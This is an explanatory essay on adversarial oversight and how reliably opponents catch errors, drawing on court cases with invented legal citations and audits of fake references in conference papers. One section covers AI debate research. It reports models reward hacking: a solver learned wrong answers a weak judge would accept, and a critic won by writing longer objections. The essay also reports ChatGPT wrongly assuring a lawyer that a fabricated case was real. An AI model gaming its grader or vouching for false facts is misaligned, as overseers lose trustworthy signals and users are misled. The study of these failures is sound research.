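# Oversight that depends on an opponent who can check the record

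## What an opponent needs in order to catch an error

Adversarial oversight catches errors by involving three parties: one who makes a claim, one who gains if the claim is false, and one who decides whether to accept it. Common-law courts rely on it. Software companies use a version of it when they pay outsiders to find security holes, and since 2018 AI researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Besides arguing, the opponent can often show evidence from a source such as a law library, a running program or a case file.

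In the simplest case, a lawyer cites a decision that does not exist, and the other side discovers this by looking it up. This happened in the New York Appellate Division's *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), a borrower's appeal in a foreclosure case. The borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The bank's lawyers identified them, suggested that AI might have produced them, and asked for sanctions. The judges could then check the citations themselves. The citation for one of them, *Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan*, led to an Illinois case with a different name, and no reported state or federal case had the name given in the brief.

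### The record and the truth

Published case law was the *record* in that dispute, a source that all parties accept as settling a claim. The bank was the *challenger*, the party who gains if someone shows the claim to be false. The appeals court was the *judge*, the party who decides whether to accept the claim and who usually knows less about it than the others. The bank's lawyers also had *access*, the practical ability to consult the record. Access takes permission, money and time.

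The challenger gives the judge a *pointer*, a specific place in the record that the judge can check with little effort. In the New York case, the pointer showed that something was absent from the record. This worked because a case citation gives a volume and a page, so anyone with a database can look there and see that the cited case is missing.

A record can also be wrong about the *ground truth*, which is what is actually the case, whether or not anyone can find it out. The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, produced records that were badly wrong. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in the software made branch accounts show losses that had never happened, and that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had known before the rollout that it could do this. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and branch workers in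 England and Wales relying on Horizon data, which it presented as wholly reliable. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for losses.

In those trials the challenger was the Post Office. It disputed the postmasters' claim that they had taken nothing, and it used its full access to the record to show courts a shortfall that they could see in the accounts. Each step of the challenge succeeded, even though the postmasters were telling the truth. Postmasters had complained almost from the start that the data was false, but the accounts could not settle whether the record itself was reliable. Two High Court judgments in 2019, in a group action by about 555 claimants, finally established that it was not.

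### Four conditions and their product

To catch a false claim with a record, four things have to hold, in this order:

1. The record covers the claim: it holds something that contradicts it.
2. The challenger can reach that part of the record.
3. The challenger looks.
4. The judge, shown the pointer, can confirm that it refutes the claim.

The chance of a catch is the product of four probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

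P(catch) = P(covers) × P(can reach | covers) × P(looks | covers, can reach) × P(confirms | covers, can reach, looks)

This is the chain rule of probability, so the rate of looking has to be measured among challengers who can reach the record. Suppose challengers can reach the record half the time, look 80% of the time when they can, and never look when they can't. The chance that a challenger looks is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Someone who surveyed all challengers would find that 40% of them look, and might then multiply 0.5 by 0.4 and get 0.2, which is too low because it counts the missing access twice.

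As a hypothetical example, if coverage is 0.95, access 0.9, looking 0.8 and confirmation 0.95, their product is about 0.65. About a third of false claims would then get through, even though each figure is fairly high.

If coverage alone drops to 0.05, the chance of catching an error falls to about 3%. Claims about what a company will do next year have low coverage because there is nothing yet to look up. If access alone drops to 0.05, the chance is about 4%, even though the record exists and may contradict the claim. A suspect facing a sealed warrant application, for example, cannot open the police file, which may show that the officer's sworn statement is false.

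Poor checking also gives about 4%, and it is easy to overlook because everything needed to catch an error is in place. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, describes a California dispute over visits to a pet dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without pointing them out, and the trial court missed them too, although the law library was complete.

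Confirmation can fail even within a record that works well for other claims. The borrower's lawyer in the New York appeal also cited a real case, *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo*, for the rule that a foreclosure is void where a trust was not properly formed, but the court in that case had held the opposite. Anyone can confirm that a case is missing, but to confirm that a lawyer has misdescribed one, the judge has to read and understand it. Appeals judges do this routinely, but a juror shown the same page might well be unable to. If the chance of confirmation is 0.05, the chance of catching the error is back to about 3%.

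The share of false claims caught can't exceed the smallest factor in the product. If challengers check the record only one time in twenty, only 5% of false claims will be caught, even with perfect coverage, universal access and an infallible judge. Money spent on a better archive would then be mostly wasted, and would do more good as a reward for checking.

The formula also doesn't cover true claims. Horizon shows why we also need to know the chance that the same procedure condemns someone who is right.

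### When a falsehood pays

A catch rate of 0.65 is mediocre for filtering out errors but much better for deterring them, because the party making the claim can anticipate being caught.

Suppose an author gains *g* from a falsehood that goes uncaught, loses *L* from one that is caught, and neither gains nor loses by being honest. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the author gains (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average by lying, which is positive only when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, that threshold is 0.2. At a catch rate of 0.65, lying loses the author 22.5 on average, so an author who calculates the average gain would be honest.

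If coverage, access and confirmation stay at their comfortable values, the challenger has to look only about one time in four to bring *p* up to the threshold of 0.2. But when one condition has collapsed and *p* is around 0.04, the same falsehood has an average payoff of 8, and the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 240 to bring that payoff down to zero.

This is a simplified version of the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of other uses of their time. Becker lets the offender keep the proceeds and then pay a penalty, so a gain of 10 and a fine of 50 amount to the same net loss of 40. Catching people costs money and a fine costs society little, so the model has the awkward implication that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish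 those few severely. People with judicial experience tend to think that the chance of being caught deters more than the size of the penalty, but in Becker's model that is true only of offenders who like risk.

It is unclear how far any of this describes real lawyers. In the New York appeal, the borrower's five filings contained at least 23 fabricated cases, and more than half of them came after the bank had raised the problem. The New York Appellate Division fined the lawyer $5,000, partly to deter others. But it imposed the fine only when it decided the appeal, so only the prospect of a fine could have influenced those filings. The lawyer, who admitted using AI, also told the court that he had checked his papers. Someone who does not know that a citation is false isn't weighing *g* against *L*. If a penalty works on such a person, it does so by making it worth the trouble to check.

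### How a verdict trains an AI model

Deterrence is more literal in AI, where a judge's decisions can directly shape how a model behaves. The wider research problem is called *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing resources and having several highly capable systems debate, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. So far this is mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case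 of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

*Debate* is the proposal closest to a courtroom. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The idea rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

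Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a training signal. A model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model served as judge and voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers did not use the correct answers to set the debate rewards, only to measure what was happening.

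Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. This is *reward hacking*, which means learning to score well with the grader without doing the task better. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track correctness for much longer.

These rewards change the deterrence condition slightly, because honest answers can now earn a reward too. Let *p* be the chance that a vote goes against a false answer and *q* the chance that one goes against a true answer. A false answer earns 1 − *p* on average and a true one earns 1 − *q*. Where the model could give either, training favours the true answer only if *p* is larger than *q*. A critic who defeats every answer is therefore no use. Kenton and colleagues had this problem in early trials. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer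 objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers, so they had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found on code and logic problems that debate helps only when the critic tells right from wrong better than the judge does alone.

### Checking everything, and only arguing

A judge could check every claim or rely on challengers to point out errors. Political scientists call these approaches "police-patrol" and "fire-alarm" oversight, terms that Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) traces to a 1984 article by Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. A police-patrol overseer routinely looks for problems, while a fire-alarm overseer waits until someone who has noticed a problem complains.

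Patrols have the advantage of not depending on anyone else having a motive to look, but they take a lot of time. At five minutes a citation, a judge would spend more than eight hours looking up all 100 citations in a brief, but only half an hour checking six that the opponent had pointed out. Overseers may also have little reason to spend that time. Brookings cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that members of Congress gain few votes from the work. Courts don't routinely patrol either. In the New York appeal, fabricated cases also turned up in an earlier motion by the borrower that had already won him relief.

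An opponent who can't point the judge to evidence is in a much weaker position than one who can. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip. If nobody reveals the coin, two debaters can argue about heads or tails, but the judge learns only who sounds surer. This is true even if both debaters saw the coin, because neither can show it to the judge.

When material is too large to show the judge in full, debaters can reveal small parts of it, in the extreme case a single pixel of an image. The pixel counts as evidence only because the debater can choose which one to show but cannot change its colour. Economic theorems about "provable evidence" similarly assume that a party can make certain statements only if they are true of that party.

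## Invented case citations in court

### How the court checked the cases in Mata v. Avianca

People occasionally cited made-up cases before chatbots, but the problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On 1 March his lawyers filed a response citing decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had supposedly paused the time limit.

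Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Avianca's lawyers looked the cases up and, on 15 March, told the court that they could not find most of them. The few they did find did not support what Mata's lawyers had cited them for. Avianca's lawyers listed seven missing cases by name and citation, so the judge could look up each one. Castel also ran a search and could not find several of the cases.

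A failed search is limited evidence that a case was invented, because a real case might be unpublished or missing from one database. Castel therefore ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies of nine decisions, and warned that he would dismiss the suit if they did not. On 25 April they said that they could not find one of the nine, and filed what looked like copies or excerpts of the other eight, six of which ChatGPT had written.

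To find out whether these documents were genuine, Judge Castel started with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which looked like a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and asked that court about it. According to his *Order to Show Cause* (2023), the court's clerk replied that nobody named Varghese or Vargese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number on the copy belonged to a different case, and the volume and page numbers belonged to another, from a different court. Castel checked the numbers on two more of the decisions, and all of them belonged to other cases. One of the fakes, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

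Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had written the response, had looked for *Varghese* himself and found nothing. His firm subscribed to a research service called Fastcase, but had only limited access to federal cases, and he told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. He knew of free websites where he could have typed in a citation. He also asked ChatGPT, which had given him the case, whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

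Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that the cases were bogus, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers had questioned them. In June, Castel sanctioned both Schwartz and the colleague who had signed the response, along with their firm.

### Counting the cases that courts caught

Since then the known cases have multiplied. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites one tracker's total of 1,345 incidents as of April 2026, involving 803 people who were representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. Demir reported in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that a public tracker listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

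We cannot tell from these numbers how many invented citations get through. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a matter only if a court or tribunal discussed the AI use more than in passing, and in general only if it found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The 2,203 caught cases could come from any total of 2,203 or more. If courts catch 90% of such filings, about 245 got through, and if they catch 10%, nearly 20,000 did. A rising count could mean that people are filing more fakes or that more people are checking.

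Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early models invented or mismatched about a quarter of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

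Two independent searches of the same filings would give a rough estimate of how many contain invented citations. Suppose opponents found 60 such filings, judges separately found 50, and 30 were on both lists. The judges then found half of the opponents' 60. If they also found about half of all such filings, the total is about 100, and both groups missed about 20. But a judge who has read the opponent's complaint is not searching independently. Crude fakes are also likely to end up on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

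Such an estimate would require knowing how often the opponent noticed the error before the judge did, and nobody seems to have published that count. Charlotin's tables list the party that used AI, the kind of error and the penalty, but not who discovered the error. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases from the same database that involved lawyers, but combined the cases that opponents had exposed with those that judges had.

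Opponents catch invented citations in some cases and miss them in others. Opponents flagged them in *Mata*, in the New York foreclosure appeal, and in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case. In *Flycatcher*, they reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In the cases that follow, opponents missed the errors even though they could have checked the law library.

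### Fakes that the other side missed

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening appellate brief were fabricated. They came from AI tools that her lawyer had used. Most of the cases were real, so someone who checked only that they existed would have found little wrong. But the brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics," and neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision, so a word search would have exposed the quotation almost at once.

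In *Noland*, the judges discovered the fake citations themselves. They ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000 to the court, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, although they considered the appeal frivolous. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) identified this refusal as what set the case apart from hundreds of similar ones. One reason for the refusal was that the opponents had not alerted the court to the fakes, and seem to have learned about them only when the court demanded an explanation. Another was that they had not filed a sworn statement of their fees, so they might not have been paid even if they had noticed the fakes.

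The opponents also had a fairly weak motive to check, because a lawyer who expects to win anyway gains little from looking up every quotation. They had won in the trial court, and they won again on appeal because the plaintiff's legal arguments failed on their merits.

In the California dog-custody dispute, Joan Pablo Torres Campos's lawyer had a much stronger reason to check the citations, because the fake cases were helping the other side win. After the trial court refused Torres Campos visits to the dog, his lawyer drafted the written order. The draft contained the two fake citations that the other side's lawyer had introduced, and the court signed it, according to Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers Who Never Checked*.

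Torres then appealed, arguing that the court had relied on cases that did not exist. In *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the objection. His own lawyer had missed the problem and then submitted an order that repeated it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The order therefore stood, even though anyone could confirm that the cases were fake. The court also imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had introduced the cases and continued to rely on them, according to Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries*.

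*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe how a fake case can gain authority from genuine court documents that repeat it. Even people who know a case is fake can launder it by accident. In *Mata*, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief, though they soon caught the mistake. Court opinions that discuss fake cases also enter the legal databases, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how database companies have chosen to represent them.

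In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Neither side had complained when the judge noticed the problem while reviewing the city's motions and raised it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). The court then considered sanctions against all four lawyers in its *Sanctions Order* (2026), and ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* (2026) reports that it removed lawyers for both parties from the case. Either side could have exposed the other's invented cases by looking up the citations, but lawyers who have not checked their own citations are unlikely to check their opponent's.

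### Should lawyers have to check their opponents' citations?

Some judges now think lawyers should check their opponents' citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota trial court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up an opponent's cases, which turned out not to exist. The ABA Journal reports that the court described a basic check of the other side's citations as part of a lawyer's obligation to respond to arguments. The court did not sanction the lawyer, however, because he had cited no fake cases himself.

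The main argument for a duty to check an opponent's citations is that a lawyer must already read the opponent's cases to answer them. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, makes this point in the ABA Journal and treats careful reading of the other side's cases as part of representing a client zealously. Finding a fake case also helps the client because it can weaken the opponent's brief. If nobody finds it, a court may base its decision on law that does not exist. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a Texas federal court that gave this reason when urging lawyers to flag such errors.

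In practice, lawyers often read an opponent's brief more selectively. UIC Law Library describes *Landberg v. City of New York*, a New York appeal in a woman's lawsuit over a fall on a sidewalk. The judges found that her lawyer's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten more. When they asked both defendants' lawyers why they had not said anything, the city's lawyer explained that she had read the brief but had concentrated on the part about the city. Reading this way is understandable because it saves the client money, but in this case it meant that neither defendant's lawyer effectively challenged the citations.

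Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope." The federal rule on filings requires lawyers to make sure that evidence and law support what they submit, and the ABA's model rule on candour forbids them to make false statements to a court. Wilkinson argues that these rules should not reach a lawyer who neither signed the bad filing nor misled anyone. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no general duty to investigate every filing by the other side.

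A duty to check an opponent's citations also makes a lawyer's client pay for the other lawyer's carelessness. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents, clerks and judges badly placed to do this work. To be sure of finding a single fake, the opponent would have to look up every citation in the brief.

The decisions so far are less severe than a duty backed by sanctions. *Nuvola* ended in criticism, and *Noland* in a refusal to award fees. The dog-custody ruling was harsher, but it doesn't quite fit Wilkinson's objection, because Torres's lawyer had put the fake cases in her own document. Refusing fees seems the more defensible approach, since it gives the opponent a reason to check citations without punishing anyone for another lawyer's mistake. But it works only where a court would otherwise have awarded fees, and the client bears the loss.

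### From missing cases to misdescribed ones

A duty to check is only useful if checking works, and whether it does depends on the kind of error. Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested this with LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

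They then gave 390 of the excerpts to AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free non-profit database of court opinions. The agent that found the most errors ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Its recall (the share of the errors it found) appears below with a weaker model's.

| Error | How to check it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the volume and page | 100% | 100% |
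| The name and citation belong to different cases | Compare the name with the one at that page | 100% | 100% |
| The page number for the passage is wrong | Find the passage in a copy with page numbers | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| The quotation is wrong | Search the opinion for the exact words | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| The holding is misdescribed | Read the opinion and interpret it | 83.2% | 60.3% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with search tools and 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one of the errors. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Newer models may do better on both measures. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark had an error. Errors are probably much rarer in real briefs, so a larger share of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

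Confirming that a quotation is wrong is almost as easy as confirming that a case does not exist. The researchers created misquotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as "carve-outs" with "exclusions," so the meaning stayed the same and only a comparison with the original text could reveal the error.

Checking a holding, the legal point that a court decided, takes more interpretation. In one excerpt, the original brief cited a case for the point that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory dismissal. The researchers changed this to say that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law. To catch the change, a checker has to work out how far the court's reasoning extends.

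Reading the text is still enough to confirm most of the planted errors. A second expert reviewed 40 misdescribed holdings and agreed with the labels on 95% of them; the rest were borderline. But the researchers made these descriptions wrong on purpose, while a lawyer who stretches a precedent will usually try to keep the description defensible. In *Landberg*, one judge felt the need to explain that the misrepresentations were too serious to "merely reflect a difference of opinion," an explanation no judge would need to give for a case that does not exist.

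It is also hard to show that a real opinion doesn't address a point. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave language models the full text of New York appeal decisions and asked whether each decision supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither. The best models were right up to 97% of the time, but models were generally worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. A challenger can show the judge a passage that contradicts a claim, but the judge may have to read all of a long opinion to confirm that it never mentions something.

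In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The true share is probably higher if these errors are harder to notice than invented cases, as the benchmark suggests.

### Unequal access to the law library

The low score for page numbers has a different cause. The agents often couldn't get a copy of the opinion with the official page numbers, which would have settled the question. The page numbers come from commercial publishers, and for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis have them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. A more capable model with the same access would have the same problem.

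American court opinions belong to the public, but no single free service holds them all. The federal courts' own system charges by the page. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 a search. They also searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from the original briefs, and about a tenth were missing.

These gaps can make genuine cases look fake. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that did not turn up in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5, which more often tried other sources, flagged 25%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations in legal briefs are invented, and a free database lacks those 20 and 98 of the 980 real ones. Only about one in six of the missing citations would be fake, whereas all of them would be if the database were complete.

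People without lawyers are worst off because they are the least likely to have a legal database subscription and the most likely to rely on a chatbot. In Charlotin's database, Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases in which people representing themselves had submitted invented material, and 114 involving lawyers. Of those lawyers' firms, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. A duty to check the other side's citations would burden the same people most.

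Citations are easier to check in Canada, where the law societies fund CanLII, a free database with judgments from every Canadian court and generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal cited by Liu and colleagues could therefore reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

### Questions of fact

Even a free and complete law library covers only the law. *Noland* also involved a dispute over whether a road accident had happened. The defendants' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, had asked for a later trial date, stating under penalty of perjury that an SUV had run him over while he was riding a scooter. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that this was a false excuse to gain time. The trial court found that the evidence did not support the accusation, and the appeal court saw no reason to overturn that finding. The judges could refute the plaintiff's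 quotations by reading the cases, but they could not use published cases to check Yadegari's account. Medical records might have helped. In a criminal trial, the crucial document may be in a file that prosecutors have not handed over.

In *Mata*, Castel had to decide whether the cases were real and whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith, which depended on what they had known and when. Schwartz produced undated screenshots of ChatGPT responses stating that *Varghese* existed. In May he presented them as evidence that the chatbot had misled him, but in June he said that he had already suspected the case was fake when he asked, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. He also changed his account of where his colleague had signed a statement to the court, from Schwartz's office to the colleague's own.

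Castel found bad faith partly because he could compare these explanations and see that they kept changing. That method works only when witnesses contradict their own earlier accounts. If two witnesses give different accounts of a private conversation and both stick to them, the judge has no record to check and has to decide whom to believe.

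## Invented references and unseen data in peer review

In scientific peer review, other researchers read a manuscript and advise the journal or conference editors on whether to publish it. A reviewer can look up a reference about as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. Exposing a fake case hurts the lawyer's opponent, but a reviewer gains almost nothing by exposing a fake reference. Reviewers are usually unpaid and anonymous, so they don't get public credit for the discovery.

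Some reviewers compete with the authors they are judging, but at a large conference this competition is a very weak motive. Ansari (2026) reports in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. If NeurIPS had a fixed number of places, a reviewer who got one accepted paper thrown out would free one place, and more than 16,000 rejected papers would compete for it.

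### Counting the invented references

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of papers from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Their program, RefChecker, first looks for each reference in five bibliographic databases. According to its documentation (Russinovich, *RefChecker*), the program flags a reference as suspicious if none of the databases has it, if its link is broken, or if its link or identifier leads to a different paper. It also flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% of the names match.

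A language model then searches the web for a page devoted to the cited work. If it finds a better match than the databases did, the program compares the details again before giving a verdict. A mention in some other paper's reference list does not count as finding the work. This rule is sensible because fake references can get into the databases. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, found that Google Scholar listed some invented papers because AI-generated papers had cited them.

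Russinovich and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong. They ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names. By this definition, the share of invented references was usually below 1%. But each paper has many references, and in 2025 roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers had them too. One conference-wide scan cost about four cents a paper, so scanning every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost a little over $200.

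The one-in-twenty figure depends heavily on how often the program is wrong. If every paper had 50 references, all genuine, and the program wrongly flagged 0.7% of references at random, about 5% of papers would still have two or more flagged references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried RefChecker on 104 references they had verified by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Their test included lesser faults, such as wrong venues, so this error rate does not apply to a count of invented references alone.

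Another audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), withdrew the main result of its first version, which had reported that 17% of the citations it checked in AI survey papers could not be traced. The researchers' own software had produced the apparent fakes by running identifiers together with the words after them, losing the spaces in titles, and mistaking pieces of tables for references.

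False flags are unlikely to explain the rise, since a program should make roughly as many mistakes on old papers as on new ones. Russinovich and colleagues found increases at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues, whose study Badalova and Mayr summarise, used the share of unmatched references from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that about 147,000 invented citations appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025.

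Invented references in papers have also become more common. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), found them in 20 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers, or 2.59% of the total, in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) manually confirmed three invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, in 2025 and 17 in 2026. In biomedicine, an audit published in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026.

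GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, produced a lower estimate for NeurIPS. It scanned 4,841 of the 2025 papers, had staff check whatever the software flagged, and reported 100 invented references in 53 papers, or about 1% of papers. Stringhini and Blackburn later ran their own program, Hallucinator, on 50 of those 53 papers. Authors had by then corrected 26 of the 100 references. Hallucinator found 71 of the other 74 and 36 more, so GPTZero had missed at least 36 of 136 invented references, or about a quarter, in papers it had flagged. It probably also missed some papers altogether. The true share for NeurIPS is therefore probably above 1%, but whether it reaches 5% depends on RefChecker's error rate.

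### What the reviewers overlooked

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 cases by their most obvious fault:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Everything about the reference is invented | 66 |
| Real and false details are mixed | 27 |
| A working identifier leads to an unrelated paper | 4 |
| The reference contains unfilled placeholder text | 2 |
| The title is plausible, but no such work exists | 1 |

The mixed references are the hardest to notice. One cites MuSR, a real paper about testing how well language models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and names the wrong conference. A reviewer who knows the paper would recognise the title and move on. The placeholders are the easiest to notice. One lists the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and includes a note that the web address will be updated later. One of the wholly invented references is a paper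 by "John Smith and Jane Doe."

Ansari reports that each of the 100 references combined at least two kinds of fault, and argues that this layering explains why reviewers missed them. But Ansari's method gave each reference both a primary and a secondary label, so the 100% result was more or less guaranteed. The layering also matters only to someone who checks one detail at a time. Searching for the title would have exposed most of the wholly invented references.

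### Time or motive

Reviewers have a reasonable excuse for not checking references, because it takes a long time. Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 187 papers from a security conference, with about 52 references each. At a minute per reference, a reviewer would need most of an hour to check one paper. For comparison, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which reviewers spent just under two hours on a whole manuscript.

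Doubtful references take longer to check. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a checker over 2.2 million citations in papers from eight AI and security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid.

But a reviewer can notice "Firstname Lastname" in a second, and a paper containing it still got through. Telling reviewers to look did not solve the problem either. Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026) that the NeurIPS board told Fortune it had asked reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations.

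Xu and colleagues also surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Among all respondents, 91.5% said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, and 3.2% said reviewers were. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about citations may care about them more than most. Still, the answers suggest that many reviewers don't think checking references is their job. They also tend to assume good faith, whereas a lawyer expects the other side to exaggerate.

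Reviewers may never have seen some of the fake references. Authors revise their papers after acceptance, and reviewers normally don't read the published version. The audits of published papers can't separate fake references that reviewers missed from those that authors added later.

Lack of motive therefore looks like the larger problem for individual reviewers, but people need less motive when checking costs less. Checking a paper costs four cents, so a conference that cares even slightly about its reputation can afford to do it. Most of the people who found the fake references had something to gain. GPTZero was advertising a product, and its co-founder told Fortune that ICLR had since hired the company to check submissions. Academic researchers got publications from their audits.

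### Conferences that check every reference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) announced during the review process for its 2026 conference that invented references violated its code of ethics. It said it would "desk-reject" papers that contained them, which means rejecting them for breaking the rules, whatever reviewers thought of their merits. At first it relied on area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, to find these papers.

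ICLR also used software that extracted the references from submissions and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references and the programme chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and gave authors a way to appeal. Its retrospective gives 779 desk rejections out of 19,525 submissions, but that total includes other violations.

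This is police-patrol oversight, but it is affordable because software handles the first pass and people spend time only on what it flags.

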